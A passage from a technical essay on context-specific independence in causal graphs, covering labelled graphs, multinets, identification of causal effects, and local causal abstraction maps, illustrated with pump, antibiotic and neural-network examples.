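| A → F | C = 1, with B = 0 or B = 1 |
| B → F | C = 0 or C = 2, with A = 0 or A = 1 |
| C → F | A = 0 and B = 0; A = 1 and B = 1 |

In the last row, the mode is irrelevant because the motors are either both off or both running, so it makes no difference which one the flow follows. Together, the three labels reduce the 12 rows in the table for F to two distinct distributions, one for when the motor that the flow follows is running and one for when it is off.

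### Maximal and regular graphs

Different labels can describe the same set of independences, which makes graphs hard to compare. Consider an alarm with three parents: the power supply, a switch that arms it, and a door. Suppose the labels contain only the following information about what happens when the power is off:

- The door makes no difference if the alarm is armed.
- The door makes no difference if the alarm is not armed.
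- Arming makes no difference if the door is closed.

It follows that when the power is off, arming makes no difference if the door is open, either. An armed alarm then behaves the same with the door open as with it closed. With the door closed, an armed alarm also behaves like an unarmed one, and for an unarmed alarm the door makes no difference. But "power off, door open" isn't in the label on the arrow from the arming switch. A labelled graph is *maximal* if it has no such omissions, so that adding any entry to a label would impose a new restriction on the probabilities. Pensar and colleagues prove that two maximal graphs with the same arrows describe the same independences only if their labels are identical.

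A maximal graph is *regular* if no label contains all possible assignments to the other parents. An arrow with such a label has no effect in any context, so we should delete it. We need to check for maximality first, or we might miss a useless arrow. Suppose the labels on a different alarm say that the door is irrelevant unless the power is on and the alarm is armed, and that arming is irrelevant whenever the power is on. With the power on, an armed alarm then behaves exactly like an unarmed one, for which the door is irrelevant. So the door never matters, although its label contains only three of the four possible assignments. Making the graph maximal adds the fourth, which shows that we should delete the door's arrow.

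Any labelled graph has a regular maximal version that describes the same independences. In this version, no arrow is vacuous in every context.

### From labels to context-specific graphs

A context need not give values to all the other parents of a variable. The context C = 0 doesn't specify whether motor A is running, whereas every entry in the label on B → F specifies both A and C. Pensar and colleagues therefore say that a context *satisfies* a label if it fixes at least one of the other parents and every way of filling in the remaining ones gives an assignment in the label. The context C = 0 satisfies the label on B → F because the label contains both (A = 0, C = 0) and (A = 1, C = 0). The context A = 0 doesn't satisfy it, because the label doesn't contain (A = 0, C = 1).

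To form the context-specific graph, we delete every arrow whose label the context satisfies and keep the labels on the others. CSI-separation then applies d-separation to this graph.

We can also use the context-specific graphs to check whether two labelled graphs are *equivalent*, meaning that they imply the same ordinary and context-specific independences. Two graphs without labels are *Markov equivalent*, meaning that they imply the same independences, exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders between unconnected parents. Pensar and colleagues extend this test to labelled graphs. For each assignment of values to all the variables, they form the context-specific graph of each labelled graph and check whether the two results are Markov equivalent. Two regular maximal graphs are equivalent if and only if this is true for every assignment, assuming that,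 for each graph, some distribution has exactly the independences that the graph implies. In practice, we need to vary only the variables that affect which arrows are vacuous.

For example, reversing the arrow between gender and badge in the guard's graph, while keeping the label {spy, visitor}, gives an equivalent graph. For workers, both graphs connect every pair of variables, so neither has a collider with unconnected parents. For spies and visitors, both have only the arrows h → g and h → b. No amount of data about people at the entrance could therefore favour one graph over the other. Only one is plausible as a causal claim, though, because taking away someone's badge doesn't change their gender.

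However, reversing arrows can change which context-specific independences a labelled graph can represent. Suppose we keep g → b and reverse both arrows from h, so that gender and badge point to the type of person. Without labels, this graph would be Markov equivalent to the original. But the badge now has only one parent, gender, so there is nowhere to put the label.

### Learning labelled graphs from data

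Pensar and colleagues also developed a way to find a labelled graph for a given data set. Their program makes random changes to the arrows, adds labels to each new graph one entry at a time as long as the score improves, and keeps the best graph it finds. The score combines how well the graph accounts for the data with a penalty on labels. Without the penalty, the program tends to find dense graphs with complicated labels. Normally, extra arrows are costly because they require more probabilities, but labels can cancel out this cost by merging rows of the tables. In data on six risk factors for heart disease from 1,841 people, the program found five arrows and 12 free parameters when the penalty was so strong that it ruled out labels. With a weak penalty it found seven arrows but only 11 parameters. Counting parameters therefore wouldn't prevent overfitting, so the penalty is instead

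$$P(G_L) \propto \kappa^{\dim(G) - \dim(G_L)}, \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1$$

where the exponent is the number of parameters that the labels save. If κ is 1 there is no penalty, and if it is close to 0 the program uses no labels. To choose κ, they test how well the resulting graphs predict data that the program hasn't seen.

They tested this on simulated data from a labelled graph with 20 arrows, measuring how far the learned distribution was from the true one (zero means identical). Labels helped when there was enough data and a suitable penalty, but made the learned distribution much less accurate when there was little data and a weak penalty. With 250 observations and a weak penalty (κ = 0.5), the program found 23 arrows and the distance was 0.70, compared with 0.24 without labels. With 2,000 observations and κ = 0.3, it found the correct arrows and the distance was 0.012, compared with 0.043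 without labels. The version without labels found the correct arrows only at 4,000 observations. The test used only this graph and a version of it without labels, so we can't infer how large the benefit would usually be.

### Many graphs or one

A multinet is easier to read if we already know the context. To see what matters in mode 2 of the pump, we look at the graph for mode 2. In a labelled graph, we first have to work out which labels the context satisfies. But if we want to know when motor B affects the flow, we can read the label on a single arrow in the labelled graph, whereas with a multinet we have to compare all three graphs.

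They also differ in what they can express. The contexts in a multinet come from the distinguished variable, so a multinet based on the pump's mode can't show that the mode is irrelevant when both motors are in the same state. The labels on the arrows from C do show this. If the flow and the lamp are both somewhat unreliable, the difference is visible in the number of probabilities that the whole pump model needs:

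| Model of the pump | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28 |
| Multinet with one network per mode | 20 |
| Labelled graph | 8 |

Part of the difference arises because the multinet repeats the probabilities of the two motors in every mode, although they don't depend on the mode. The rest comes from the labels on C → F and C → L, without which the labelled graph would need 16. These labels are relevant to the question about human concepts because they show that a useful context need not be a mode. In every mode, water flows and the lamp lights up if both motors are running, and neither happens if both are off.

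Other structures are possible only in a multinet. A labelled graph can't show that the limousine doesn't help to tell spies from visitors. A label on an arrow restricts the child's other parents, but the limousine variable's only parent is h, and "spy or visitor" restricts h itself. In a multinet, an arrow can also point in opposite directions in different contexts. On a walkie-talkie channel, the sound at the first handset determines the sound at the second while the first person is speaking, and the reverse is true while the second person is speaking. A single graph with both arrows would have a cycle, which the definition of a labelled graph rules out.

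Whether a multinet or a labelled graph grows faster depends on how the contexts arise. Suppose a room has ten lamps, each with its own switch and dimmer, and a dimmer matters only if its switch is on. Every combination of switches leaves a different set of active arrows, so a multinet that shows all of them needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 networks. A labelled graph needs ten labels with one entry each. Now suppose there is one lamp with 11 binary parents, one of which is a main breaker that makes the other ten irrelevant when it is off. A multinet needs two networks. In the labelled graph, each of the arrows from the other ten parents has a label with 512 entries, because an entry has to give a value for every parent except the one the arrow comes from. Pensar and colleagues shorten such lists with an asterisk that stands for any value, but the reader still has to check all ten labels to see the breaker's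 full effect.

In a staged tree, each possible sequence of events is a path through the tree, and two branching points have the same colour if the probabilities of what happens next are the same at both. Staged trees can express context-specific independence and cases in which some events are possible only after certain others, but they quickly become very large as variables are added.

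## When a context-specific independence is a fact about causes

As the guard's example showed, two labelled graphs can describe the same independences even though only one of them is plausible as a causal claim. Labelled graphs and multinets, as defined so far, describe only what we'd learn about one variable by observing another. If an arrow from one variable to another is vacuous in some context, it doesn't follow that changing the first variable in that context would leave the second unchanged.

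To draw that conclusion, we need the assumptions behind a structural causal model. Each variable's table has to describe the mechanism that produces its value, and an intervention on one variable has to leave the other mechanisms unchanged. Under these assumptions, the labels are claims about mechanisms too, so "B → F is vacuous in mode 0" means that starting or stopping motor B in mode 0 would not change the flow.

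### Interventions as contexts

Tikka and colleagues use labels to represent interventions in the graph. They give each variable X an extra parent I_X, which is 0 or 1. If I_X = 0, X depends on its other parents as usual. If I_X = 1, X is set from outside, and every other arrow into X has no effect. The label on each of those arrows lists this case along with any contexts it already listed.

For example, the switch S controls motor A, and the label on S → A now contains I_A = 1. If we merely see the motor running, we can infer the switch is probably on. But if someone starts the motor by hand (I_A = 1), S → A is vacuous, and we learn nothing about the switch.

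The usual notation for the probability of Y when someone sets X is P(Y | do(X)). With the extra parent, this becomes an ordinary conditional probability:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = P(Y \mid X, I_X = 1)$$

An intervention is therefore a context like any other, and we can use CSI-separation to work out what it affects. This also simplifies *do-calculus*, Judea Pearl's three rules for turning statements about interventions into statements about observations, each with its own condition on the graph. Tikka and colleagues show that a single rule, the definition of context-specific independence, covers all three. Together with ordinary probability theory and reasoning by cases, it can derive everything do-calculus can. They assume that all variables are binary and that every combination of values has a nonzero probability.

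### An effect that do-calculus can't identify

An effect is *identifiable* if the graph and the probabilities of the observed variables determine it. If it isn't identifiable, two models can have the same graph and fit the same observations but disagree about the effect. The main example that Tikka and colleagues give has four variables, of which L is unobserved:

A → X, L → X, A → Y, L → Y, X → Y

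We can read this abstract example as a study of an antibiotic. X is 1 if a patient gets the antibiotic, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers within three days. A is the type of infection, 0 for bacterial and 1 for viral, and L is the patient's general health, which nobody recorded. Doctors choose at random which patients with bacterial infections get the antibiotic. Patients with viral infections get it if they insist, and healthier patients insist more often. But antibiotics don't work on viruses. So L → X is vacuous if A = 0, and X → Y is vacuous if A = 1.

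We want to know what share of patients would recover if all of them got the antibiotic. Do-calculus can't answer this question. It doesn't use the labels, and without them the path X ← L → Y stays open because we don't know L. With the labels, we can deal with each type of infection separately:

- **Bacterial infections:** The patients who got the antibiotic are no healthier than the others, so their recovery rate is what we'd see if everyone got it. In symbols, P(Y | do(X), A=0) = P(Y | A=0, X).
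- **Viral infections:** The antibiotic has no effect, so giving it to everyone would leave the overall recovery rate unchanged. In symbols, P(Y | do(X), A=1) = P(Y | A=1).

Giving someone an antibiotic doesn't change which type of infection they have, so we can weight the two results by how common each type is:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = P(A=0)\,P(Y \mid A=0, X) + P(A=1)\,P(Y \mid A=1)$$

Suppose 60% of the infections are bacterial, 80% of the patients with bacterial infections who got the antibiotic recovered, and 30% of all patients with viral infections recovered. If everyone got the antibiotic, the share who recover would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60.

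The usual way to adjust for A is the *back-door formula*, which uses the recovery rate of treated patients for both types of infection. If 50% of the treated patients with viral infections recovered, it gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68. This is too high because these patients were already healthier than average. For instance, half of all patients with viral infections might be in good health, and 55% of those might recover, compared with 5% of the rest. If 90% of the treated viral patients are in good health, 50% of the treated group recovers even though the antibiotic does nothing. In the graph, X is a collider between I_X and L, so conditioning on X opens a path from I_X to Y through L. In the bacterial context, this path is closed because the arrow L → X is vacuous.

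The labels are needed because the same data would also fit a model in which health is irrelevant and the antibiotic does help against viruses. In that model, 0.68 would be the correct answer. We can rule that model out only because we know that antibiotics don't work on viruses.

In another of their examples, an observed variable W acts much like an intervention node. When W = 1, the unobserved common cause no longer influences X, so P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y | X, W=1). People who look for natural experiments are looking for variables like W.

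### How hard identification becomes

For graphs without labels, known algorithms decide in polynomial time whether an effect is identifiable. Tikka and colleagues prove that deciding non-identifiability is NP-hard for graphs with labels, so probably no algorithm is fast on all of them. Their program searches through possible derivations. They tested it on random graphs with seven to nine variables, two of them unobserved, and allowed 30 minutes per graph. Any formula it returns is correct. If it returns none, the effect may still be identifiable, because nobody has shown that its rules are complete for labelled graphs.

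Tikka and colleagues prove that an effect may be non-identifiable even if it is identifiable in every context, so we can't always identify an effect by running one of the fast algorithms on each context-specific graph and combining the results. Suppose the antibiotic acts on fever, recovery depends only on whether a patient has a fever, and unrecorded health affects both who gets the antibiotic and who has a fever. We can estimate the recovery rates with and without fever from the data, but not how many patients would have a fever if everyone got the antibiotic, so we can't weight the two rates.

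We must also supply the method with all the labels, including any that depend on unobserved variables. *Causal Effect Identification with Context-specific Independence Relations of Control Variables* (2021) uses only contexts made up of *control variables*, which are observed and have no parents, like the type of infection in the example. We then need to know only which arrows disappear for each setting of these variables.

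A similar pattern appears in imitation learning. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) considers a program that learns to drive from recordings of an expert that omit the speed limit. The program can copy the expert in heavy traffic, where the expert's speed doesn't depend on the limit. Allowing for context-specific independences makes it NP-hard to decide whether imitation is possible, which otherwise takes a single d-separation test. Imitation is possible overall only if it is possible in every context-specific graph, and this condition is sufficient only under a further assumption about the graph.

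### A changed mechanism or a limited range

The labels in the antibiotic example came from medical knowledge. If we infer them from data instead, an arrow can look vacuous in a context even though the mechanism there is the same as in every other context.

Suppose a pump lifts water into a tank on a hill. The flow F depends on the motor's speed V, but below a speed of 20 the water doesn't reach the tank:

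$$F = \max(0,\; V - 20)$$

By day, the controller runs the motor at a speed of 30 or 40. At night it runs the motor at 10 or 20, just fast enough to keep the pipe from freezing. The flow at night is therefore always 0, so it is independent of the speed in that context. A second pump is identical except that a valve closes at night.

| | Speeds in the data | Flow in the data | Flow if someone sets the speed to 40 |
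|---|---|---|---|
| Either pump, day | 30 or 40 | 10 or 20 | 20 |
| First pump, night | 10 or 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Second pump, night | 10 or 20 | 0 | 0 |

The two pumps produce the same data, and V → F looks vacuous at night for both. But if someone turns the motor up to 40 at night, the first pump delivers water and the second doesn't. The independence is therefore a fact about how the controller usually behaves in the first pump, but about the mechanism in the second.

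Günther, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables*, call this the *support problem*, after the term for the set of values that can occur under a distribution. The definition of context-specific independence allows this problem because it covers only combinations of values with nonzero probability, and a speed of 40 at night has probability zero. Tikka and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every combination has nonzero probability. The controller would then sometimes run the motor at 40 at night, and with enough data we could tell the two pumps apart. In practice, data always cover a limited range. Even if the speed affects the flow within that range, the effect can go unnoticed when the speed varies only a little and the flow measurements are noisy.

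### Several graphs for one context

Should the graph for the first pump at night include V → F? Rabel, Günther and colleagues (2024) argue in *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* that the answer depends on the graph's purpose, and they distinguish several graphs. Each graph combines a set of mechanisms with a set of states, and it includes an arrow X → Y if changing X alone changes Y somewhere among those states. Let R be the variable that sets the context.

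| Graph | Mechanisms | States considered |
|---|---|---|
| Union | As they are, with R free to vary | Those that occur in any context |
| Descriptive, for R = r | With R fixed at r | Those that occur when R = r |
| Physical, for R = r | With R fixed at r | Those that occur in any context |
| Counterfactual, for R = r | With R fixed at r | Those that would occur if someone set R to r |

At night, the descriptive graph omits V → F for both pumps. The physical graph keeps the arrow for the first pump, because the night-time mechanism would respond to daytime speeds, and omits it for the second. The descriptive graph is enough for predicting the flow under the usual controller, but anyone who plans to change the speed needs the physical graph.

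Every arrow in the descriptive graph is also in the physical graph, and every arrow in the physical graph is also in the union graph. The counterfactual graph can contain arrows that are in none of the others. For example, a safety device might switch a machine off whenever its cabinet is damp. Damp would damage the machine if it were running, but it never runs while the cabinet is damp, so even the union graph has no arrow from damp to damage. If someone overrides the device, damp can damage the machine. The physical graph therefore doesn't cover every intervention either, since it is based only on states that have occurred in some context.

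### Telling the two cases apart

The easiest way to find out whether a mechanism has changed is to look for overlap between contexts. If the controller ran the motor at 30 on a few nights and no water flowed, we could conclude that something other than the speed was responsible. Rabel and colleagues propose a test based on this idea. The test learns the relation between two variables from all the data, then checks whether that relation would have been detectable in the context in question if it had still held there. The absence of an influence is evidence of a changed mechanism only if the relation would have been detectable.

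Their example is a weather station whose power normally depends on the angle of its solar panels. One day the angle stops making any difference, and a technician finds that the mechanism that turns the panels is broken. Later the same thing happens at night. In daylight, the angle would have affected the power if the mechanism had been working, so the mechanism must have changed. At night there is no light, so the angle wouldn't matter whether or not the mechanism worked. The mechanism might still be broken, but the data are no evidence of that, and the technician should look for another cause.

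The rest of the graph can also help. Fixing R changes a mechanism only if R is one of its inputs, so an arrow into Y can disappear from the physical graph only if R is a parent of Y. Rabel and colleagues illustrate this with a quantity that depends on temperature only above freezing, so the two are independent in winter. If the season affects the quantity only through temperature, there is no evidence that the mechanism differs between seasons. A label can't record this independence, because labels can involve only the quantity's other parents, and the season isn't one of them.

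The pumps show that this rule can go wrong. Once we know the speed, knowing whether it is night doesn't help to predict the flow of either pump, so the data suggest no direct arrow from R to F. The rule then keeps V → F at night, which is correct for the first pump but wrong for the second, where the valve does depend on R. Since the two pumps produce identical data, no method that uses only the data could be right about both. The rule is a preference for the simpler explanation, which is a sensible default but risky for someone about to intervene.

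Another option is to choose a better context variable. Günther and colleagues note that the support problem arises because the data lack a variable for whether the threshold has been passed. For the first pump, that variable would be "the speed is at most 20" instead of "it is night". An intervention that keeps the speed in this range can't bring the influence back.

However, a context of this kind depends on other variables in the system. Günther and colleagues give the example of dry soil. Soil moisture depends on both rainfall and evaporation, so it is a collider between them. If we look only at data from dry soil, rainfall and evaporation become correlated even if neither affects the other. Restricting data to one context can therefore create spurious dependences as well as hide real influences. The graphs in the table don't contain arrows for these spurious dependences, because they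 are defined in terms of mechanisms, not correlations.

Rabel and colleagues show that the independences in the data usually reveal most of the descriptive graph, but they construct a case in which selecting by context hides that an arrow is vacuous. Their results are theoretical and cover a single context variable, with no unobserved common causes. They leave the effects of small samples to future work.

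### Later work

In *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts*, Rabel and Runge (2025), two of the same researchers, extend the approach to unrecorded contexts. They start from the observation that changes tend to be local. A few local changes can combine into a very large number of contexts for the whole system, as with the ten lamps and their switches. Their method therefore tests directly whether two variables are always independent, always dependent, or dependent in only part of the data, instead of first dividing the data into contexts and learning a graph for each. But their experiments use linear mechanisms, which have no flat stretches, and arrows that actually switch off, so they provide no evidence that the method could tell the two pumps apart.

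In *Symmetries and Causality*, Rabel and Runge (2026) ask how to combine data from different sources to predict the effect of a change. For example, a factory may want to replace one step of a production process with a new version that has been tested only on its own. Their theory assigns each mechanism the set of data points to which it applies, and treats interventions as mechanisms too. They explicitly leave out observational support, so the theory doesn't establish how far we can trust a mechanism outside the range of values in the data.

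### Neural networks

Rabel and colleagues also apply their distinction to neural networks. In a network where every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, the causal graph has an arrow between every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, which isn't informative. But if we consider only pictures of cats, many neurons give a constant output, and the descriptive graph has far fewer arrows. This could be why the network's behaviour on cat pictures can be explained briefly even though the full graph is dense. They offer this as a new perspective and don't test it.

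Many neurons compute the larger of zero and a weighted sum of their inputs, so they have the same flat stretch as the first pump. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, u + v − 1) from two earlier neurons u and v, and on every cat picture one of these is 1 and the other is 0. The output is then always 0, so the descriptive graph for cat pictures has no arrow from u or v to the output. If an interchange intervention on a cat picture with u = 0 and v = 1 sets u to 1, its value on another cat picture, the output becomes 1. This swap puts the network into a state that no cat picture produces. The arrow from u therefore counts as vacuous for cat pictures if the claim only has to hold on the pictures themselves, but not if it also has to hold under such swaps.

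## A map that holds within one context

Whether an arrow is vacuous can depend on which states and interventions we consider, as with the neuron and the cat pictures. We also need to know which states and interventions are covered before we can check a claim like "in mode 0, 'the pump is on' means that motor A is running". This could mean only that the two match in the states that normally occur in mode 0. It could also mean that starting motor A would have the effects a person expects from switching on the pump.

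Exact transformation compares two whole models. To make a claim about one context, we can keep the equation from exact transformation and specify where it has to hold.

### The four parts of a local map

A *local map* consists of:

1. a context c, such as C = 0
2. a set D of low-level states in which c holds (all of them or only some)
3. a set of allowed interventions, none of which can take the system out of D
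4. a map τ_c that translates each state in D into a high-level state and has no value for states outside D

We also require τ_c to reach every high-level state. The local map is correct if

$$\tau_c\big(M_i(b)\big) = M^*_{\omega_c(i)}\big(\delta_c(b)\big)$$

for every allowed intervention i and every input b that puts the low-level model into a state in D. An input to the pump is a setting of A, B and C, and δ_c translates it into a value of P.

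The translation of interventions, ω_c, follows from τ_c by a rule from Beckers and Halpern, which we can apply to the states in D. We take all the states that are compatible with a low-level intervention and translate them. If the results are exactly the high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, the high-level counterpart sets those variables to those values. If the results include every high-level state, the counterpart is to do nothing. In all other cases the intervention has no counterpart, and we can't allow it.

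In mode 0, let D contain every state with C = 0, including states where someone has poured water through the pipe by hand. The map τ₀ gives P the value of A and copies F and L. If we set A to 1, the compatible states translate into all the high-level states with P = 1, so the counterpart is to set P to 1. If we set B to 1, A, F and L can still have any values, so the counterpart is to do nothing.

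Suppose motor A is off and motor B is running. If we start motor A, water flows and the lamp lights, as the person's model predicts for P = 1. If we stop motor B, nothing changes in either model. If we pour water through by hand, the lamp stays dark in both models. The equation holds in all three cases, and also for every other allowed intervention in mode 0.

### Which parts already exist

Restricted sets of interventions go back to the original definition of exact transformation, and Beckers and Halpern give an example in which the restriction is necessary. The low-level model describes an object by its mass m, speed v and height h. The high-level model describes it only by its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Fixing only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so the corresponding high-level intervention is to do nothing. But changing the mass of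 a moving object does change its energy. Beckers and Halpern solve this by allowing only interventions that set all three quantities or none of them.

Another of their examples is the closest precedent for a local map. It is abstract, but we can picture it as two rooms, each lit if either its own switch or a shared master switch is on. The high-level model has one variable for each room, lit or dark. Turning the master switch off leaves every combination of lit and dark rooms possible, so it too counts as doing nothing in the high-level model, even though it may darken both rooms. The high-level model is therefore not an abstraction of the low-level one. It becomes one if every allowed intervention includes turning the master switch off, because each room then depends only on its own switch. Beckers and Halpern use the example to show how two of their definitions differ, but don't develop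 it into an account of contexts.

They force the context to hold, whereas a local map can also use only the inputs on which the context already holds. For the pump, the two methods are equivalent because the mode has no parents. If other variables determined the mode, forcing it could produce combinations of values that never occur otherwise.

Existing work also uses partial maps. In their work on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues let both τ and ω be undefined for some states and interventions. In a 2021 proof about a small network that does addition, Geiger and colleagues use a partial function to translate ten binary values into a digit. Pîslar and colleagues use a separate translation δ for inputs, which makes it easy to exclude some inputs.

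The requirement that τ reach every high-level state is more contested. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) points out that the original definition of exact transformation doesn't include it, but a later version by Geiger and colleagues does. Another example from Beckers and Halpern gives a reason to include it. Suppose a switch is added to a model, so that the original equations hold when the switch is at 1 and the equations can be anything when it is at 0. If τ maps every state of the original model to a state with the switch at 1, the larger model satisfies the original definition, whatever its equations are at 0. Without the requirement, a local map could similarly appear to confirm parts of a person's model that no allowed intervention would test.

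Rubenstein and colleagues require that ω reach every high-level intervention, so a person who decides to "switch the pump on" can do so by at least one low-level intervention. In mode 0, that intervention is starting motor A.

The remaining step is to tie the partial map to a context and check which arrows are vacuous there. This step, and the results about the pump that follow from it, don't come from the literature. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) mentions the 1996 paper by Boutilier and colleagues only in a footnote comparing the two papers' uses of the word "context".

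### The pump, mode by mode

We can use the context-specific graphs to look for P. In mode 0, both arrows that remain after we delete the vacuous ones start at motor A, so the obvious candidate for P is A. In mode 1, both start at motor B, so the candidate is B. In mode 2, one starts at each motor. Because the person's model contains only F = P and L = P, we need a value of P that equals both the flow and the lamp for each setting of the motors.

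| Motors | Mode 0 | Mode 1 | Mode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | F = 0, L = 0, so P = 0 | F = 0, L = 0, so P = 0 | F = 0, L = 0, so P = 0 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | F = 0, L = 0, so P = 0 | F = 1, L = 1, so P = 1 | F = 0, L = 1, no value of P |
| A = 1, B = 0 | F = 1, L = 1, so P = 1 | F = 0, L = 0, so P = 0 | F = 1, L = 0, no value of P |
| A = 1, B = 1 | F = 1, L = 1, so P = 1 | F = 1, L = 1, so P = 1 | F = 1, L = 1, so P = 1 |

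In mode 0, P has the same value as A in all four rows, and in mode 1 it has the same value as B. Each of these modes has a correct local map. In mode 2, with only motor A running, water flows and the lamp is dark. In the person's model, this can't happen unless someone intervenes directly on the flow or the lamp.

We could try to avoid separate maps by including the mode in the cell of P. The function for the cell {A, B, C} could return the value of A in mode 0 and the value of B in mode 1. But in mode 2 with only motor A running, it would have to return 1 to match the flow and 0 to match the lamp. Beckers and Halpern require a value for every setting of the cell, so under their definition no map works for the whole pump. Under the definition by Geiger and colleagues, the function can be undefined for the two conflicting states, so a single partial map works. But their interventions set whole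 cells, so to switch the pump on, we'd have to set both motors and the mode together. With a separate map for mode 0, we can start motor A and leave everything else alone.

A map can still hold in mode 2 if D contains only the states in which C = 2 and both motors have the same value, and if we allow only interventions that set both motors together to the same value, along with interventions on the flow and the lamp. Then P is the value that the motors share, and the equation holds. Setting just one motor might take us out of D, which is why the definition lists D separately from the context. The same map works in every mode, because the mode makes no difference when the motors agree, so it is the only one of these maps that is safe to use without knowing the mode.

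To compare these options, suppose that the three modes are equally likely and that the four settings of the motors are too. We set whatever a map identifies with P to 0 or 1 at random, and count the prediction as correct if both the flow and the lamp turn out as expected. If the map identifies P with motor A in every mode, the prediction is always correct in mode 0. In modes 1 and 2 it is correct only if motor B has the value we chose for motor A, which is half the time. The average is (1 + ½ + ½)/3 = 2/3.

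| What P refers to | Coverage | Correct predictions where the map applies |
|---|---|---|
| A everywhere | all states | 2/3 |
| A in modes 0 and 2, B in mode 1 | all states | 5/6 |
| A in mode 0, B in mode 1 | 2/3 | all |
| A in mode 0, B in mode 1, both motors in mode 2 if they agree | 5/6 | all |
| Both motors in any mode, if they agree | 1/2 | all |

The second and fourth rows differ only when the motors disagree in mode 2, where the second row's map makes a wrong prediction and the fourth row's map makes no prediction. The scores cover only interventions within a mode, so they don't measure what happens to P when someone switches the mode.

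### What context-specific independence contributes

Context-specific independence lets us remove variables from a cell. Suppose the cell of P in mode 0 contains both motors, and let π(a, b) be the function that computes P from them. Because F = P in the person's model, π(a, b) must equal the flow for every setting of the motors. But B → F is vacuous in mode 0, so the flow is the same for b = 0 and b = 1. So π(a, 0) = π(a, 1), and we can drop B from the cell. The same argument works for other models, as long as different values of the concept have different effects.

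A smaller cell makes the concept easier to use. In mode 0 we can switch the pump on by starting motor A, without checking or touching motor B. We can also allow interventions on motor B, since they count as doing nothing and in fact change nothing that the person's model describes. This requires that motor B not affect the flow or the lamp in any other way, such as by influencing motor A.

However, vacuous arrows do not guarantee a local map. Mode 2 has two of them, as many as modes 0 and 1, but no map covers the whole mode. Even if all the remaining arrows start at the same variable, there may be no map. For example, a fourth mode could have the flow follow motor A and the lamp serve as a warning light that comes on when motor A is *off*. The context-specific graph would be the same as in mode 0, but the flow and the lamp would always have opposite values, so the person's model would be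 wrong in every state.

Vacuous arrows are not necessary either. Suppose a different device has an alarm Y that sounds when exactly one of two motors is running:

$$Y = A \oplus B$$

The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", which is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. Changing either A or B alone always changes Y, so neither arrow is vacuous in any context that leaves its starting variable free to vary. Suppose a person has the concept "the motors are out of step", D*, and believes that Y = D*. The cell {A, B} with the function A ⊕ B gives a perfect map for all states, provided that interventions set both motors together. Setting only one motor is compatible with both values of D*, so it counts as doing nothing, but it may start or stop the alarm. Setting only the mass of the moving object causes the same problem.

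What a local map does need is that the mechanism left in the context have the form that the person's model claims. Let z be a setting of the concept's cell, and f_c(z) the value that the low-level model gives to one of the concept's effects in context c. If f* is the mechanism for the same effect in the person's model, then we need a single function π such that

$$f_c(z) = f^*\big(\pi(z)\big)$$

for every setting z that occurs in D, and for every effect of the concept. The formula assumes that variables outside the cell make no difference to the effect in D. This is where vacuous arrows help, and it is all that they contribute.

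For the pump, f* returns P unchanged for both effects, so the flow and the lamp must be the same function of the cell. Both equal a in mode 0 and b in mode 1. In mode 2, the flow is a and the lamp is b, so they are equal only if the motors agree. In the imagined fourth mode, they are a and 1 − a, which are never equal. For the alarm, π is the exclusive or itself.

*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) discusses a related condition, the *abstract invariance condition*, which rules out translating two low-level states into the same high-level state if they have different effects at the high level. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves that every constructive abstraction must satisfy it. If P is A in mode 2, the condition fails, because the states (A = 1, B = 0) and (A = 1, B = 1) both translate to P = 1, but the lamp lights up in only one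 of them.

The abstract invariance condition is weaker than what we need, because it guarantees only that *some* high-level mechanism exists. In the imagined fourth mode, defining P as A satisfies the condition and gives the high-level model F = P and L = 1 − P. This is a good abstraction of the AI's model, but it isn't the person's model, so it doesn't help much in determining whether the person's own concept applies.

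### How to avoid trivial maps

The smaller we make D and the set of allowed interventions, the easier it is for a local map to be correct. This is also one of Beckers and Halpern's objections to exact transformation. Requiring τ_c to reach every high-level state rules out the most extreme cases, such as a D in which the pump is always off.

Preventing someone from choosing D after seeing the results is harder. Suppose we defined D in mode 2 as the set of states in which the flow and the lamp agree. If we then started motor A alone and the lamp stayed dark, we could reply that the intervention had taken the system out of D, so the map did not apply. We could explain away any mismatch this way, so no experiment could refute the map.

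*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) analyses this kind of circularity. In an invented dialogue, Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that the distribution of A will stay the same if Omar intervenes to set B to 5. Omar makes B equal 5, but A changes too. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well, and she accepts his next attempt only because A doesn't change. By this standard, her prediction would come true even if B caused A. The paper proves that under such an interpretation, every causal model that fits the observed distribution also counts as correct about interventions.

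The solution is to specify which actions count as which interventions before looking at their effects. For a local map, this means defining D and the allowed interventions by variables we can check without looking at the effects the map is supposed to predict. The mode and the motors meet this requirement. So does the condition that the motors agree, although in mode 2 it picks out the same states as "the flow and the lamp agree" unless someone intervenes on the flow or the lamp. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that in ordinary science, experimental protocols and background knowledge often specify the interventions implicitly. Neural networks have no established protocol for what counts as "leaving the context in force", so researchers would have to state one.

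### Approximate maps

So far, a local map has been either correct or incorrect, which is too strict for most real systems. Suppose the pump has a small leak, so that in mode 0, water flows 4% of the time when motor B is running and motor A is off. Then B → F isn't vacuous in mode 0, and "P is A" is no longer an exact map, although "the pump is on" still has a meaning in that mode.

Beckers and colleagues replace the yes-or-no condition with a distance. For each input and each allowed intervention, they compare the two sides of the equation, and the largest difference is the error of the abstraction:

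$$d = \max_{i,\,b}\; d_H\Big(\tau\big(M_i(b)\big),\; M^*_{\omega(i)}\big(\delta(b)\big)\Big)$$

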